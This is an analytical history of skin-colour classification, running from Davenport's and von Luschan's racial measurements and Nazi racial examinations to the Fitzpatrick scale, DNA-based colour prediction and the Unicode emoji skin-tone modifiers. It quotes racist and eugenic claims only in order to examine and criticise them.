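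In 1964 the geneticists Harrison and Owen published reflectance measurements of 70 people in Liverpool with European and West African ancestry. They estimated that at least three or four genes affect skin colour, but Barsh (2003) points out in *What Controls Variation in Human Skin Color?* that the same data would also fit 30 to 40. Harrison and Owen did confirm one part of the earlier account, that the genes' effects mostly add up. People with one European and one West African parent therefore had, on average, skin of intermediate reflectance.

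Geneticists later identified some of the genes directly. *Genetic Architecture of Skin and Eye Color in an African-European Admixed Population*, a study of people in Cape Verde, located four places in the genome that affect skin colour. Their effects added up, with no sign that one version of a gene masked the other. Swapping both copies at all four would change a person's skin colour by only about a third of the range seen in the islands. In July 2026, *The genetic architecture of human skin pigmentation*, by Bose, Sengupta and colleagues, described the trait as the product of a few genes with large effects and many with small ones.

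More than two genes would also explain the observation that led Davenport to propose two. His "white" class covered everyone with N up to about 11, which could include people with a little dark pigment. If there were four equal genes, each person would have eight copies in all. Among the children of two first-generation mixed parents, 9 in 256 would then have at most one dark copy, and 37 in 256 would have at most two. Davenport's 1 in 16, or 16 in 256, lies between these figures, so his two pale people out of 32 could not establish how many genes there were.

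Davenport's five classes are even less defensible. Two genes of equal effect allow five levels of pigment, but thirty would allow 61, and neighbouring levels would be so close that small differences in sunlight or age would hide the differences between them. Davenport was right that parental colours can separate again in later generations, but they do not separate into five natural grades, as he thought.

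### From a reading to a rank

Each reading recorded the mixture of papers, or the tile, that an observer thought was closest in colour to one patch of a person's skin. Anthropologists had to add things that neither instrument could measure to make a racial claim from these readings.

Researchers often began by averaging their colour readings. In 1927 and 1928 an expedition from the Field Museum in Chicago used von Luschan's tiles to measure skin colour on the upper arms of people in Labrador. Rossi quotes its finding of "a tendency to slightly darker skin in the Indians than in the Eskimos". This modest claim could be true even if most people in the two groups had the same range of colours. But the researchers had sorted people into the two groups before comparing the averages, so the result could not show that the groups were natural units. An average can also describe almost nobody, as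 with Davenport's African-descended subjects, whose mean N would have fallen between their two clusters.

In 1931, Carleton Coon, a physical anthropologist at Harvard, sorted tile readings from northern Morocco into three named classes. Rossi reprints Coon's definitions, which are summarised here.

| Coon's class | Colours included | Ancestry he linked with them |
|---|---|---|
| Light | tiles 3, 7, 8 and 9 | a considerable share of "Nordic or North European blood" |
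| Medium | colours usual among dark-haired South Europeans | South European "brunet stock" |
| Dark | colours found in southern Europe among people with visible African ancestry, and every deeper brown | "a slight increment of Negro blood" at the lighter end |

Coon introduced these labels as descriptions of where in Europe one would normally see each colour. As a claim about Europeans, this might be roughly accurate, but it does not follow that a Moroccan who matched tile 8 had northern European ancestors, since people can have similar skin colour for different reasons. Describing colours by "blood" still encourages that conclusion, and anyone who used the labels to work out a population's ancestry would only recover the associations Coon had built into them.

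The family with the two N35 readings shows how badly colour can mislead about ancestry. Davenport's records give the ten-year-old girl's N as 35 and her twin brother's as 6, and describe him as able to pass for white. The twins had the same ancestors, yet Davenport's scheme put them two classes apart. His theory allowed for this, since siblings could inherit different numbers of dark copies, but it is much harder to reconcile with names that treat colour as a measure of ancestry.

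The last of these claims concerned character. John Beddoe, who had carried Broca's chart around the world, believed that complexion revealed temperament. In 1905 he wrote that asylum patients with mania usually had "sanguine traits", while melancholic patients and insane epileptics mostly had straight dark hair. He called this the truth beneath an "ancient doctrine", and he described it in the humoral vocabulary that Linnaeus had used for his four varieties. According to Rossi, Beddoe also regretted that England's old blond stock was giving way to a darker type, largely the children of the urban poor. He thus made colour a sign of class as well as race.

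Beddoe cited what "careful" observers could see in asylums but gave no count of patients. Even a count would have needed a comparison with the general population, because in a country where most people have dark hair, most melancholics will too. He also held that seers, prophets and people of highly nervous temperament were mostly "either very black or extremely fair", a claim that was hard to disprove because examples from both ends of the scale supported it.

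Davenport went further in 1913, although his own results weighed against such claims. Among the children of mixed couples, he found no correlation between skin colour and how curly the hair was. He inferred that other traits could also vary independently of colour. Yet he kept the idea of racial character, writing that some dark-skinned people had the "educability of the Caucasians" and some white-skinned people had the "absence of educability" of "the typical west coast African". The study contained no mental tests, and his only support was the phrase "as is well known". Davenport also regretted that no sign of "mental inferiority" was as conspicuous as skin colour. With such a sign, he wrote, society could have had separate railway cars and schools for the "feeble-minded" of every colour.

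This meets the definition of scientific racism, and nothing in the top's readings supports it. A Jamaican woman of mixed ancestry in his appendix had a better argument. She said that "a man doesn't marry for skin color" but looks for an equal in mental ability, and that a white man may find one in a coloured woman.

### Von Luschan against colour and for eugenics

Von Luschan, whose tiles supplied so many of these readings, wrote in undated notes that there was no more a yellow race than a red one. At the Universal Races Congress in London in 1911, he attributed the colour of skin and hair to environment alone. The Jewish Museum Berlin's *skin deep* adds a practical reason for his doubts about colour: sun exposure gives different parts of one body different colours. In the United States he became known as an outspoken antiracist because he insisted that Black and white people came from the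 same stock and were equals.

In the same London speech he endorsed eugenics. He listed "racial mixing" among the gravest problems of civilised nations and sympathised with American hostility to immigrants from Asia and to "less desirable elements" from eastern Europe. He admitted that anthropologists were "absolutely ignorant" of the moral and intellectual qualities of people of mixed descent, yet Rossi reports that he also declared that "natural law will never allow racial barriers to fall".

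Von Luschan had rejected colour as the marker of race but still believed in racial barriers, which is less contradictory than it seems. He was more inconsistent in warning against racial mixing while admitting that he knew nothing about its effects.

It is therefore hard to establish what von Luschan designed the tiles for. *Tool used to classify skin color in racial studies*, a catalogue record from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure, states that he designed them to classify the relative "whiteness" of "mixed-race" people, but it quotes nothing by him to support this. Rossi, who worked from his speeches and notes, finds it difficult to say whether he meant them to describe individuals or represent races. Rossi's caution seems right. Von Luschan also had little control over how the tiles were used, because anyone could buy a set from the Berlin museum. According to the Jewish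 Museum Berlin, explorers used them until the 1940s.

### Skin-colour tools in Nazi racial studies

The EHRI record covers a surviving set of the tiles in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, which received it from Friedrich Rösing in 2017. The set has 36 worn, chipped tiles in a metal tray with a sliding metal sleeve. The record describes it as a tool for eugenics studies in Germany between 1933 and 1945, but does not name a study, an examiner or anyone who was examined. Handwriting on the tray appears to refer to a university in Ulm, which may indicate a past owner but not how that owner used the set. The record is reasonable evidence that racial researchers in Nazi Germany used the tiles, but it cannot show how often or what followed from the readings.

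The evidence is stronger for a different tool, a folding cardboard chart of skin colours by the physical anthropologist Bruno K. Schultz. It came in a box with similar charts for hair colour and iris markings. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum dates its use to the 1930s and traces it to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, a centre of Nazi racial research. Otmar von Verschuer, a former director of the institute, moved the chart to the University of Münster in 1952.

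Schultz, who made a skin-colour chart, joined the Nazi Party in 1932 and worked in the SS office for race and settlement. There he developed criteria for deciding who was "racially pure" and who could join the SS, which included ancestry and the colour of a person's hair, eyes and skin. Officials in occupied countries used the same general model to select people for resettlement and "Germanisation", and in 1942 Schultz became head of the race office. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he was never prosecuted as a war criminal. Examiners probably used charts like his when they applied the criteria, but the museum's record does not document a particular case.

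Skin colour was only one of many criteria. The EHRI record lists family trees, body measurements and intelligence tests as the means racial researchers used to assign people to races. The state had already defined and ranked those races, and no reading from a tile or chart could have overturned the ranking.

Much fuller records survive of racial examinations in Vienna. According to Teschler-Nicola and Berner's *Die Anthropologische Abteilung des Naturhistorischen Museums in der NS-Zeit* ("The anthropology department of the Natural History Museum in the Nazi period"), a team led by Josef Wastl examined about 7,000 people between 1939 and 1943. The team began with Jews interned in the city's stadium and went on to prisoner-of-war camps and several villages. The anthropologists saw camp discipline as an advantage, because civilians tended to object to being measured and photographed naked or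 having plaster casts taken. At one camp, captured British officers cited the Hague Convention and stopped the team from examining English, Australian and Maori prisoners.

The photographs, hair samples and plaster casts that remain from this work prove that the examinations took place, but they are not evidence that Wastl's team used von Luschan's tiles. According to the Gedenkstätte Steinhof, a memorial site in Vienna, 440 stateless Jewish men were examined in the stadium and later murdered in the Holocaust. It also reports that anthropologists earned good fees for expert opinions on whether a person belonged to a supposed "Jewish race", and that such an opinion could decide whether that person lived or died.

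## The Fitzpatrick scale, from sunburn question to colour label

By the 1970s, anthropologists had largely stopped matching skin by eye. In 1975, Thomas Fitzpatrick, who chaired dermatology at Harvard Medical School, described four new skin categories to help decide how much ultraviolet light to give people with the skin disease psoriasis. He later added two more. Many dermatologists now use the categories to record patients' skin colour, which was not their original purpose.

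### Choosing an ultraviolet dose

The treatment, known as PUVA, combines UVA, the longer-wavelength ultraviolet light in sunshine, with a psoralen, a drug that makes skin more sensitive to it. A dose that suits one patient can burn another. Goon, Banfield and colleagues explain in *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (2021) that Fitzpatrick designed the scale for people with white skin, so that doctors could choose the right UVA dose in joules per square centimetre.

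Doctors had first tried to judge what dose a patient could tolerate from the patient's appearance. But patients with similar hair and eyes often did not tolerate the same dose, according to EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale*. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019), in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment*, add that some fair-skinned patients had toxic reactions when doctors chose the dose by hair and eye colour alone.

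Fitzpatrick's solution was to ask patients about their own skin. According to StatPearls' *Laser Fitzpatrick Skin Type Recommendations* (2023), he asked how much their sunburn would hurt after 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in early summer, and how tanned they would be a week later. People of type I burned easily, peeled and stayed sore for several days. People of type IV had no burn after 24 hours and a good tan after seven days. Types II and III lay between them.

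The Fitzpatrick scale combines answers about burning and tanning into a single type, on the assumption that people who burn more easily also tan less. If each question had four possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, and only four would fit that pattern exactly. Someone who burns badly and then tans deeply, for example, has no obvious type. In a skin cancer screening programme described in *Assessment of a new questionnaire for self-reported sun sensitivity*, 6% of participants fitted none of the four types, and in some other studies the figure was as high as 40%.

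The types still seem to have worked reasonably well for PUVA. Sommers and colleagues cite treatment studies at several centres in which only 2 to 3% of patients failed to improve or had to stop. Studies disagree on whether skin type predicts the minimum erythema dose, the smallest dose of ultraviolet that reddens a person's skin. One study of 22 people found that the dose rose steadily with type, but another of 790 white students found no significant correlation. A rough guide may be good enough for choosing a first dose, since doctors can adjust later ones, but it is a weaker basis for classifying people permanently.

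### Two types defined by colour

Fitzpatrick later added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin. StatPearls dates the addition to 1988, but Sommers and colleagues cite a chapter he published in 1986, so the earlier date is better supported.

The review *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* points out that types I to IV depend on how skin responds to ultraviolet, whereas the two added types, V and VI, depend on its untanned colour or on ethnic origin. Type V was for brown-skinned people of Asian and Latin American origin, and type VI was for dark-skinned people of African origin. StatPearls states that the initial intention was to put all Black people in type VI.

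The Illinois General Assembly's *Examples of Human Skin Types*, a table in the state's regulations, shows the change from tanning response to skin colour. Its "pigmentary response" column describes how much each of the first five types tans, but the entry for type VI is "darkly pigmented", which describes the skin before sun exposure.

The new types also came with predictions about burning that fitted many people poorly. Type VI skin supposedly never burns, but in a South African study that Sommers and colleagues cite, 95.6% of 390 Black participants described themselves as photosensitive. In California, 59% of 2,085 African Americans chose "none of the above describes me". The wording was part of the problem. In a third study, some Black participants said that their skin did not tan but got darker, which dermatologists would call tanning.

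Goon and colleagues argue that "never burns" gives patients and doctors a false sense of security. Skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, but doctors tend to find it later, when tumours are larger and more dangerous. It is reasonable to worry that a label implying no risk makes this worse. Lutz and colleagues cite the same article for the stronger claim that the scale's flaws led doctors to underdiagnose cancer in darker-skinned people. The article supports the worry, but it does not show that the scale led to underdiagnosis, because it contains no new data and does not compare diagnoses made with and without the scale.

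A better sunburn scale might not help much to predict some skin cancers in people of colour. Their melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas tend to appear on parts of the body that get little sun. Goon and colleagues take this to imply that ultraviolet may not be an important cause of these cancers in darker skin, though they also cite a study that found more melanoma among Black and Hispanic people where ultraviolet was stronger. If sunlight is only a minor cause, asking people about sunburn is of little use in estimating their risk, however well the question is worded.

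### From sun reaction to colour and race

Once two of the six types stood for brown and black, the other four were easy to read as shades of white. Ware, Dawson and colleagues suggest in *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* (2020) that the drift also occurred because dermatologists had no other widely adopted system for describing skin colour. Fitzpatrick did not encourage the racial use, and wrote that race and ethnicity were cultural and political terms with no scientific basis.

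Ware and colleagues surveyed 140 dermatologists and trainees in 2019 about when they would mention a patient's Fitzpatrick type in a clinical note. They report that 31% used it to describe race or ethnicity, 47% to describe untanned skin colour and 22% for both. These figures add up to 100%, so they may refer to three separate groups, in which case 53% of respondents used the type for race or ethnicity. If the 22% are instead the overlap between the other two groups, the share is 31%.

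Both figures are high for a scale about sunburn, but neither is a reliable estimate for dermatologists in general. The survey went out through a mailing list for professors of dermatology and at a meeting of the Skin of Color Society, 93% of respondents worked mainly at academic institutions, and the response rate is unknown. Ware and colleagues also warn that misuse may be more common among doctors without skin of colour. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference they found concerned colour rather than race and was not statistically significant.

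Researchers relabel the types too. *Exploring the Impact of Individual UVB Radiation Levels on Serum 25-Hydroxyvitamin D*, a study of vitamin D in women at high and low latitudes, asked participants which type best described the effect of sunlight on their skin. It then renamed types I and II "white", III and IV "brown" and V and VI "black". The questionnaire also asked about race, using Brazilian categories that include White, Brown and Black. A woman who burned a little and always tanned could therefore identify as White but be classed as "brown" in the analysis.

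Type numbers sometimes guide decisions for which pigment does matter. Melanin absorbs laser energy, so a laser that removes hair safely from pale skin can injure dark skin. StatPearls recommends longer wavelengths for types IV to VI. But the operator needs to know how much melanin the skin contains, and a patient's memory of sunburn is only an indirect way to estimate that. A guess based on race is a worse way.

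In their June editorial *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, Garg and McMichael (2026) report that clinicians and researchers still use the type as a proxy because the scale is easy to use and no alternative has become standard. Instruments that measure pigment cost money and are less practical in a routine appointment. Garg and McMichael recommend keeping the type for its original purpose and recording pigmentation and self-identified race separately. This would not make the type itself more accurate, but one number would no longer have to represent sunburn response, pigmentation and race.

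By then the six types had spread beyond medicine. The standard emoji skin tones use them, and *Gender Shades*, a 2018 test of face-analysis software, used them too.

### How well the types track measured colour

Sommers and colleagues compared skin type with measured skin colour in data from 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico. Each woman chose one of six descriptions of her skin. The researchers then took a spectrophotometer reading on her inner upper arm, which gets little sun. Average lightness, L\* in the CIELAB colour space, fell steadily from type I to type VI.

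| Type chosen | Wording of the description | Average L\* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | very fair, always burns, never tans | 68.0 | 2.5 |
| II | fair, burns easily | 65.1 | 6.0 |
| III | fair, sometimes burns | 60.3 | 8.5 |
| IV | beige-olive, burns minimally | 57.3 | 10.1 |
| V | moderate brown, rarely burns | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| VI | dark brown or black, never burns | 42.8 | 5.8 |

The averages are in the right order, but the readings vary widely around them. If the readings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the type IV women would have had an L\* between 47 and 67, a range that includes the averages for types II, III and V. So knowing that a woman chose type IV doesn't reveal much about how light or dark her skin is.

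Across all the women, the correlation between type and L\* was −0.77, so lightness accounted for about 60% of the variation in type. Among Black women, including Black Hispanic women, the correlation was only −0.23, or about 5% of the variation. Among white women it was −0.48. Most of the strong overall correlation came from the difference between groups. The scale could separate most of the white women from most of the Black women, but it was poor at distinguishing between Black women's skin colours.

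Some of this drop is a statistical effect. Correlations usually shrink within a group whose members are more alike, and 71% of the Black women chose type VI, so there was little variation in type for L\* to explain. But the scale can also fairly be criticised for dividing fair skin among its first three types while using a single type for everything from dark brown to black.

Race also affected the choice of type in ways that skin colour did not explain. Using a regression, Sommers and colleagues estimated that White women chose a type about 1.4 steps lower than Black women of the same age with the same measured skin colour and recent sunburn history. The figure is uncertain because the two groups' skin colours presumably overlapped only in part. But if even half of the gap is real, some women chose a type partly by racial identity.

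The study did not test Fitzpatrick's original questions. Each description combined a skin colour with a tendency to burn, so a woman with beige skin who burned easily had to ignore one or the other. Women who had been sunburned in the past year did choose lower types on average, 2.9 compared with 4.2 for the others. But sunburn also depends on time spent outdoors, and Sommers and colleagues note that Fitzpatrick based his categories on reactions to the summer sun in Boston, which may not apply at other latitudes. They suggest that clinicians assess skin colour and sun sensitivity separately.

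### Did Fitzpatrick adopt von Luschan's scale?

Lutz and colleagues write that the Fitzpatrick scale "directly adopted" von Luschan's scale in 1975 to grade skin cancer risk. They are wrong about its purpose, since Fitzpatrick wanted to set a treatment dose. For the adoption, they cite Goon and colleagues, who say only that the Fitzpatrick scale "has largely superseded" von Luschan's, which does not imply that it took anything from von Luschan's scale.

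Even the claim that Fitzpatrick's scale superseded the tiles is doubtful, since reflectance instruments had begun to replace them two decades before he published his types. The tiles recorded skin colour while his types predicted burning, so the two scales competed only once people started using the types as colour labels. The older scale never quite disappeared. *Modelling Skin Pigmentation Using the Monte Carlo Technique*, a review from April 2026, still lists both among the commonly used scales.

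Goon and colleagues also include a table that matches each Fitzpatrick type to a range of von Luschan numbers. The first range starts at 0, but von Luschan's tiles start at 1, so the table doesn't fit his scale exactly, though it could easily give the impression that the Fitzpatrick scale is a condensed version of it.

The ranges make more sense as points on a questionnaire. *Fitzpatrick skin phototype*, a leaflet from the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Agency (ARPANSA), has ten questions, each worth 0 to 4 points. The total, from 0 to 40, determines the skin type.

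| Fitzpatrick type | "Von Luschan" numbers in Goon and colleagues' table | Points on ARPANSA's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–6 | 0–6 |
| II | 7–13 | 7–13 |
| III | 14–20 | 14–20 |
| IV | 21–27 | 21–27 |
| V | 28–34 | 28–34 |
| VI | 35–36 | 35 or more |

All five boundaries are the same. The ranges differ only at the top, where the supposed tile range stops at 36, the number of the last tile. A score of 0 is possible on the questionnaire, for someone who picks the first answer every time. It is very unlikely that comparing glass tiles with skin types would produce the same boundaries by chance, so somebody almost certainly mistook questionnaire points for tile numbers.

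A rough check on the colours leads to the same conclusion. Lipnick and colleagues' values for the von Luschan colours run from an L\* of 88.6 to 28.9. If the steps were even, the average type VI woman in the Philadelphia and San Juan study, with an L\* of 42.8, would match about tile 28, but the table puts type VI at tiles 35 and 36. The average type I woman would match about tile 13, while the table gives 0 to 6. The steps are uneven and the instruments differed, but these gaps are large.

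The source of the mistake is less clear. WikiProjectMed's *Fitzpatrick scale*, a page on a medical wiki, gives the same ranges and describes them as relating the six types to von Luschan's 36 categories. Yet it calls the numbers "scores", and one of its sources is ARPANSA's leaflet, which does not mention von Luschan. Some of the page's references have retrieval dates of 2014 and 2017, so the list of ranges may be older than the 2021 table. Goon and colleagues give no source for their ranges and may have copied them from a similar page, but there is no proof of this.

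Once the ranges are explained, the table does not support the claim that Fitzpatrick's scale came from the tiles. Even a correct table would have been weak evidence, since people can convert miles to kilometres although neither unit came from the other. The scale's known origin also counts against the claim. Fitzpatrick began with four types for white patients, defined by burning and tanning, and he needed no colour samples to assign them. A reference to the tiles in one of his own papers would change this assessment, but neither Lutz and colleagues nor Goon and colleagues quote one. On present evidence, the two scales are similar in structure, and they became more so when Fitzpatrick added types for brown and black skin.

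ARPANSA's questionnaire asks about eye and hair colour, the signs that had originally misled doctors. It also gives up to eight points for how often and how recently a person has tanned. Someone who scores 13 on the other eight questions is type II if they never tan and have avoided the sun for months, but type IV, with 21 points, if they always tan and were in the sun that day. The leaflet illustrates the types with groups of people, such as "darker Africans, Indigenous Australians" for type VI, although a person's score is supposed to come from their individual answers.

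### Predicting skin colour from DNA

*The face as folded object* makes a more specific case for continuity. Dutch investigators can use a forensic tool to predict an unknown suspect's skin colour from DNA left at a crime scene, in five classes from "Very Pale" to "Dark-to-Black". The Italian geographer Renato Biasutti had earlier mapped the world's skin colours in five classes, very pale, pale, medium, dark and very dark, using data from colour matching by eye. According to the paper, the tool directly reflects his classes.

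The two sets of names are close, but in *Global skin colour prediction from DNA*, Walsh, Chaitanya and colleagues (2017) describe deriving the classes of what appears to be the same tool from the six Fitzpatrick types. They merged types III and IV, which dermatologists consider very similar, and named the resulting classes Very Pale, Pale, Intermediate, Dark and Dark-Black. Somebody may have had Biasutti's maps in mind when choosing the names, but the published method does not mention them, so the link to Biasutti rests only on the similarity of the names.

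A documented link to von Luschan's tiles exists elsewhere in this field. According to *The face as folded object*, the formula for converting tile numbers into melanin readings came from a laboratory that also studies how to predict faces from DNA. The link is through data, and using the formula does not require accepting the racial classes that the data once served.

To build their model, Walsh and colleagues tested 77 DNA variants that earlier studies had connected with pigmentation and kept 36 of them. For each variant, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of the less common version. The model multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each colour class. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

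P(class) = e^(score for that class) / sum of e^(score) over all five classes.

If the scores from Very Pale to Dark-Black are 0, 1, 2, 0 and −1, the probability of Intermediate is 7.39/12.48, or 59%, and the probability of Pale is 22%. The model predicts Intermediate, but Walsh and colleagues found that the two most likely classes together seemed to describe a person's colour best.

The model's training data came from 1,423 people, and the quality of the colour labels varied. A dermatologist examined the Polish participants in person and assessed the Irish, Greek and American ones from forearm photographs and a questionnaire about tanning. About 70 stored DNA samples from Senegal, Nigeria, Kenya and Papua New Guinea had no record of skin colour. Walsh and colleagues assigned them all to type VI, on the grounds that people in those regions have only very dark skin.

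That assumption repeats the original rule for type VI, which was to assign people by origin instead of examining them. The assumption also affects how to interpret the model's accuracy. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a random member of a class a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

| Class | People used to build the model | AUC in repeated tests on people held back |
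|---|---|---|
| Very Pale | 98 | 0.74 |
| Pale | 631 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate | 555 | 0.73 |
| Dark | 49 | 0.87 |
| Dark-Black | 90 | 0.97 |

The best result is for the Dark-Black group, which has the weakest labels. If all the unexamined samples had complete DNA data, they made up more than three-quarters of that group. A model could do well on them by recognising DNA common in certain parts of the world, without predicting skin colour.

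Walsh and colleagues also ran a stricter test on 194 other people living in the United States, whose skin they measured with a spectrophotometer. The AUC for the darkest of three groups was still 0.92, so the model had evidently learned something about pigment as well, although that group had only 20 people. It did much worse on intermediate skin, correctly identifying only about 11 of 43 people. Some of those errors arose because the model was trained on Fitzpatrick classes but tested against measured colour. An investigator who receives "Dark" or "Intermediate" as a clue to a suspect's appearance could likewise read the label as colour alone, although the classes also describe tanning.

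## Skin tones in emoji

A thumbs-up emoji can be given one of five skin tones, each with Fitzpatrick's name in its official title. The titles were assigned by the Unicode Consortium, a US-based standards body that gives every text character a permanent number so that devices from different makers can display each other's messages. The consortium added more than 600 emoji to its list of characters in 2010.

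### Two characters, one picture

A skin-toned emoji consists of a base character, usually a person or a body part, followed by a modifier character that sets the skin tone. A waving hand with medium-dark skin, for example, is U+1F44B (waving hand) followed by U+1F3FE (medium-dark skin tone), where "U+" marks a Unicode number in base 16. The sender might hold a finger on the yellow hand to open a palette of tones and choose one. The phone sends both numbers, and the recipient's phone shows a brown hand if its font has a single picture for the pair. Otherwise, it shows a yellow hand followed by a brown square, so the recipient can still tell that the sender wanted a particular tone. If the sender picks no tone, the phone sends only U+1F44B, and the hand stays yellow.

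| Modifier | Official name | Everyday name |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3FB | EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-1-2 | light skin tone |
| U+1F3FC | EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-3 | medium-light skin tone |
| U+1F3FD | EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-4 | medium skin tone |
| U+1F3FE | EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-5 | medium-dark skin tone |
| U+1F3FF | EMOJI MODIFIER FITZPATRICK TYPE-6 | dark skin tone |

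Davis and Holbrook (2026) keep the same five modifiers in *Unicode Emoji*, the August 2026 draft of version 18.0 of the emoji standard. They suggest a yellow (RGB 255, 204, 34) for emoji without a modifier, but they give no colours for the five skin tones and note that the exact shades may vary. Unicode's character charts are also black and white. Unicode therefore defines the five categories, while Apple, Google and other companies choose the colours. A hand emoji sent from one phone can appear in a different shade on another, even if both companies follow the standard. In *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018) describe the differences between platforms as slight, with the same order from light to dark on all of them.

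Skin tones are harder to provide for groups of people, because the combinations multiply. A man and a woman holding hands can have 5 × 5, or 25, combinations of tones. For two women, Unicode at first recommended only 15, five with matching tones and ten with different ones, because it ignored who stood on the left. It soon added the other ten. A family of four would need 5⁴, or 625, combinations for each mix of genders. After companies assessed the work involved, the emoji subcommittee of the Unicode Consortium (2020) recommended leaving families without skin tones, and Davis and Holbrook now encourage designers to draw them as generic figures such as silhouettes. For all eight of the other group emoji, including the handshake and the wrestlers, Unicode now recommends, as of Version 18.0, versions in which everyone has the same skin tone, one for each of the five tones.

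### How Unicode chose the tones

Emoji began on Japanese mobile phones in 1999, and Unicode adopted the phone companies' sets so that other devices could exchange emoji with those phones. Nearly all the people in these sets had light skin. *One part politics, one part technology, one part history* (Miltner, 2021) quotes a complaint from a 2013 petition to Apple that only two of more than 800 emoji resembled people of colour: a man who looked "vaguely Asian" and another in a turban.

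Katrina Parrott's company, Cub Club Investment, released an app called iDiversicons that October, with emoji in a range of skin colours. In her *UTC Document Submission* of April 2014, Parrott asked Unicode to add the app's images to the standard. She had more than 900 characters by then, and pointed out that Apple had just called publicly for more diverse emoji. In August her company proposed five tones, labelled olive, ivory, toffee, chocolate and bronze, in *Applying Color Theory to the World of Emoji* (2014).

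Unicode adopted neither Parrott's images nor her shades. Its plan came from Peter Edberg of Apple and Mark Davis of Google, whose *Proposed enhancements for emoji characters* (2014) compared sets of three, four, five and six tones. They thought that fewer tones would be simpler to use and cheaper to draw, but were unsure whether people would feel better represented by a few broad groups or by many narrow ones. Unicode's technical committee settled on five, merging Fitzpatrick's two lightest types. Edberg and Davis record the consensus but give no specific reason for the merger. They cite Parrott's app, which also had five tones, as one of the options, so her work may have influenced the number.

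Edberg and Davis preferred the Fitzpatrick scale because it was "a recognized classification system without negative associations" that cosmetics and fashion designers also used. They knew that it concerned reactions to sunlight and that its colours varied from one chart to another. "Without negative associations" was too generous, since Fitzpatrick's two darkest types were originally assigned by ethnic origin. They even linked to ARPANSA's leaflet on the scale, and at least the version with the questionnaire illustrates the types with groups of people. Still, they needed categories that companies in many countries would accept, and most other lists of skin colours have a history at least as troubled.

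Using modifiers also meant adding only five new characters. Edberg and Davis counted more than 170 characters that might need skin tones, so encoding every version separately would have added over 850.

Everson (2014), in *Proposal to encode Portrait Symbols in the SMP of the UCS*, thought this was still far too much. He argued that the petitions were about a few faces, not thumbs or weightlifters. He wanted four new versions of each of 13 people, or 52 characters, whereas Unicode's plan required companies to draw 835 pictures (167 × 5). He also warned that a stray press of the backspace key could delete an invisible modifier and turn an emoji of a black woman yellow, and that people would compare toned emoji to actors in blackface. His own plan had a worse flaw, because it left the existing characters as Fitzpatrick types I and II, so a plain "woman" would have been officially white and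 every other woman a variant.

Everson was more persuasive about the round smiley faces. *Selectors for emoji skin tone* (Edberg and Davis, 2014) had listed dozens of them as suitable for skin tones, but Everson had never heard anyone complain about yellow smileys. Three years later, the smileys on Twitter still could not take a skin tone. Everson had also heard someone suggest using the modifiers to turn the white cake emoji into chocolate cake, and he feared endless requests for colours. Unicode did later allow coloured versions of other emoji, such as a black cat, but it used coloured squares rather than the skin-tone modifiers. Version 18.0 recommends only four of these combinations.

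Fitzpatrick's name entered the official Unicode names because of a dispute about the word "skin". In August 2014 the proposed names ran from LIGHT SKIN TONE to DARK SKIN TONE. Some national members of the International Organization for Standardization, which also had to vote on the characters, objected. According to an email that Miltner reproduces, they wanted neither "skin tone" nor "skin" in any name and regarded the subject as an "American problem". Numbered Fitzpatrick types avoided the word. The dispute explains only the names, because the August papers had already based the tones on the Fitzpatrick scale, although Miltner presents the scale itself as the answer to the objection. Official Unicode names can never change, but the everyday names can, and they now use almost the same wording that the objectors rejected, such as "light skin tone".

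The Unicode Consortium proposed skin-tone modifiers in *Proposed Draft UTR #51, Unicode Emoji* (2014) and accepted public comments until January 2015. A news report, *Emojis tackle racial diversity* (2014), quotes the draft's explanation that people worldwide wanted emoji to reflect human diversity, "especially for skin tone". Apple added the modifiers to its phones in April 2015, about two months before Unicode published the first numbered version of its emoji standard. Google added them in Android 7.0 in August 2016.

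### Inside Unicode's mailing lists

Miltner investigated how an almost entirely light-skinned emoji set had passed Unicode's review. She collected 969 items covering 2007 to 2014: 585 emails from Unicode's public list, 331 from a members-only list and 53 official documents. She coded them by theme and compared what members wrote with the organisation's formal positions. She also interviewed one senior member, whom she gives the pseudonym David Johns.

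Johns told her that the uproar over race had caught Unicode by surprise, through "a lack of foresight", but the emails show that some members had foreseen it. In December 2008 one of them pointed out that the Japanese sets contained a Westerner, a Chinese man and an Indian man but nobody from other ethnic groups, and suggested that adding people from those groups would be more tactful. Others called the drawings stereotypes. Unicode responded by renaming characters. The character first listed as "blond person" became "Western person" and then "person with blond hair", and "man with long moustache" became "man with gua pi mao", the Chinese word for a type of skullcap. The name of the man in the turban was left unchanged, and the problem was then marked as fixed in the project's log.

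The modifiers set off a similar argument in 2014. The lightest tone had the lowest number, so one member expected keyboards to show it first and proposed reversing the order. He compared the planned order to the segregated buses of the American South. A colleague replied with mock character names such as "front of the bus" and "driving the bus". Another called the matter a tempest in a teapot and said he would listen when "actual people of colour" complained. The public review also drew an objection to the order. Davis (2015), in *Recommended Disposition on Feedback for PRI 286 & related Emoji docs*, responded by promising to make clear that the numbers need not determine the order users see. The numbers stayed the same, and companies could choose the display order.

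Miltner attributes all this to colourblind racism, the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's term for explaining racial inequality by supposedly non-racial causes. Her records strongly support the narrower conclusion that members raised racial concerns early and that Unicode treated these concerns as a problem of labels. The claim of colourblind racism depends more on interpretation. Unicode had a practical reason to copy the Japanese sets whole, since a missing character would have broken messages, but that does not explain why it answered complaints about drawings by changing names. As Miltner acknowledges, the emails are no substitute for a record of what members said in closed meetings, and her one interview does not fill that gap.

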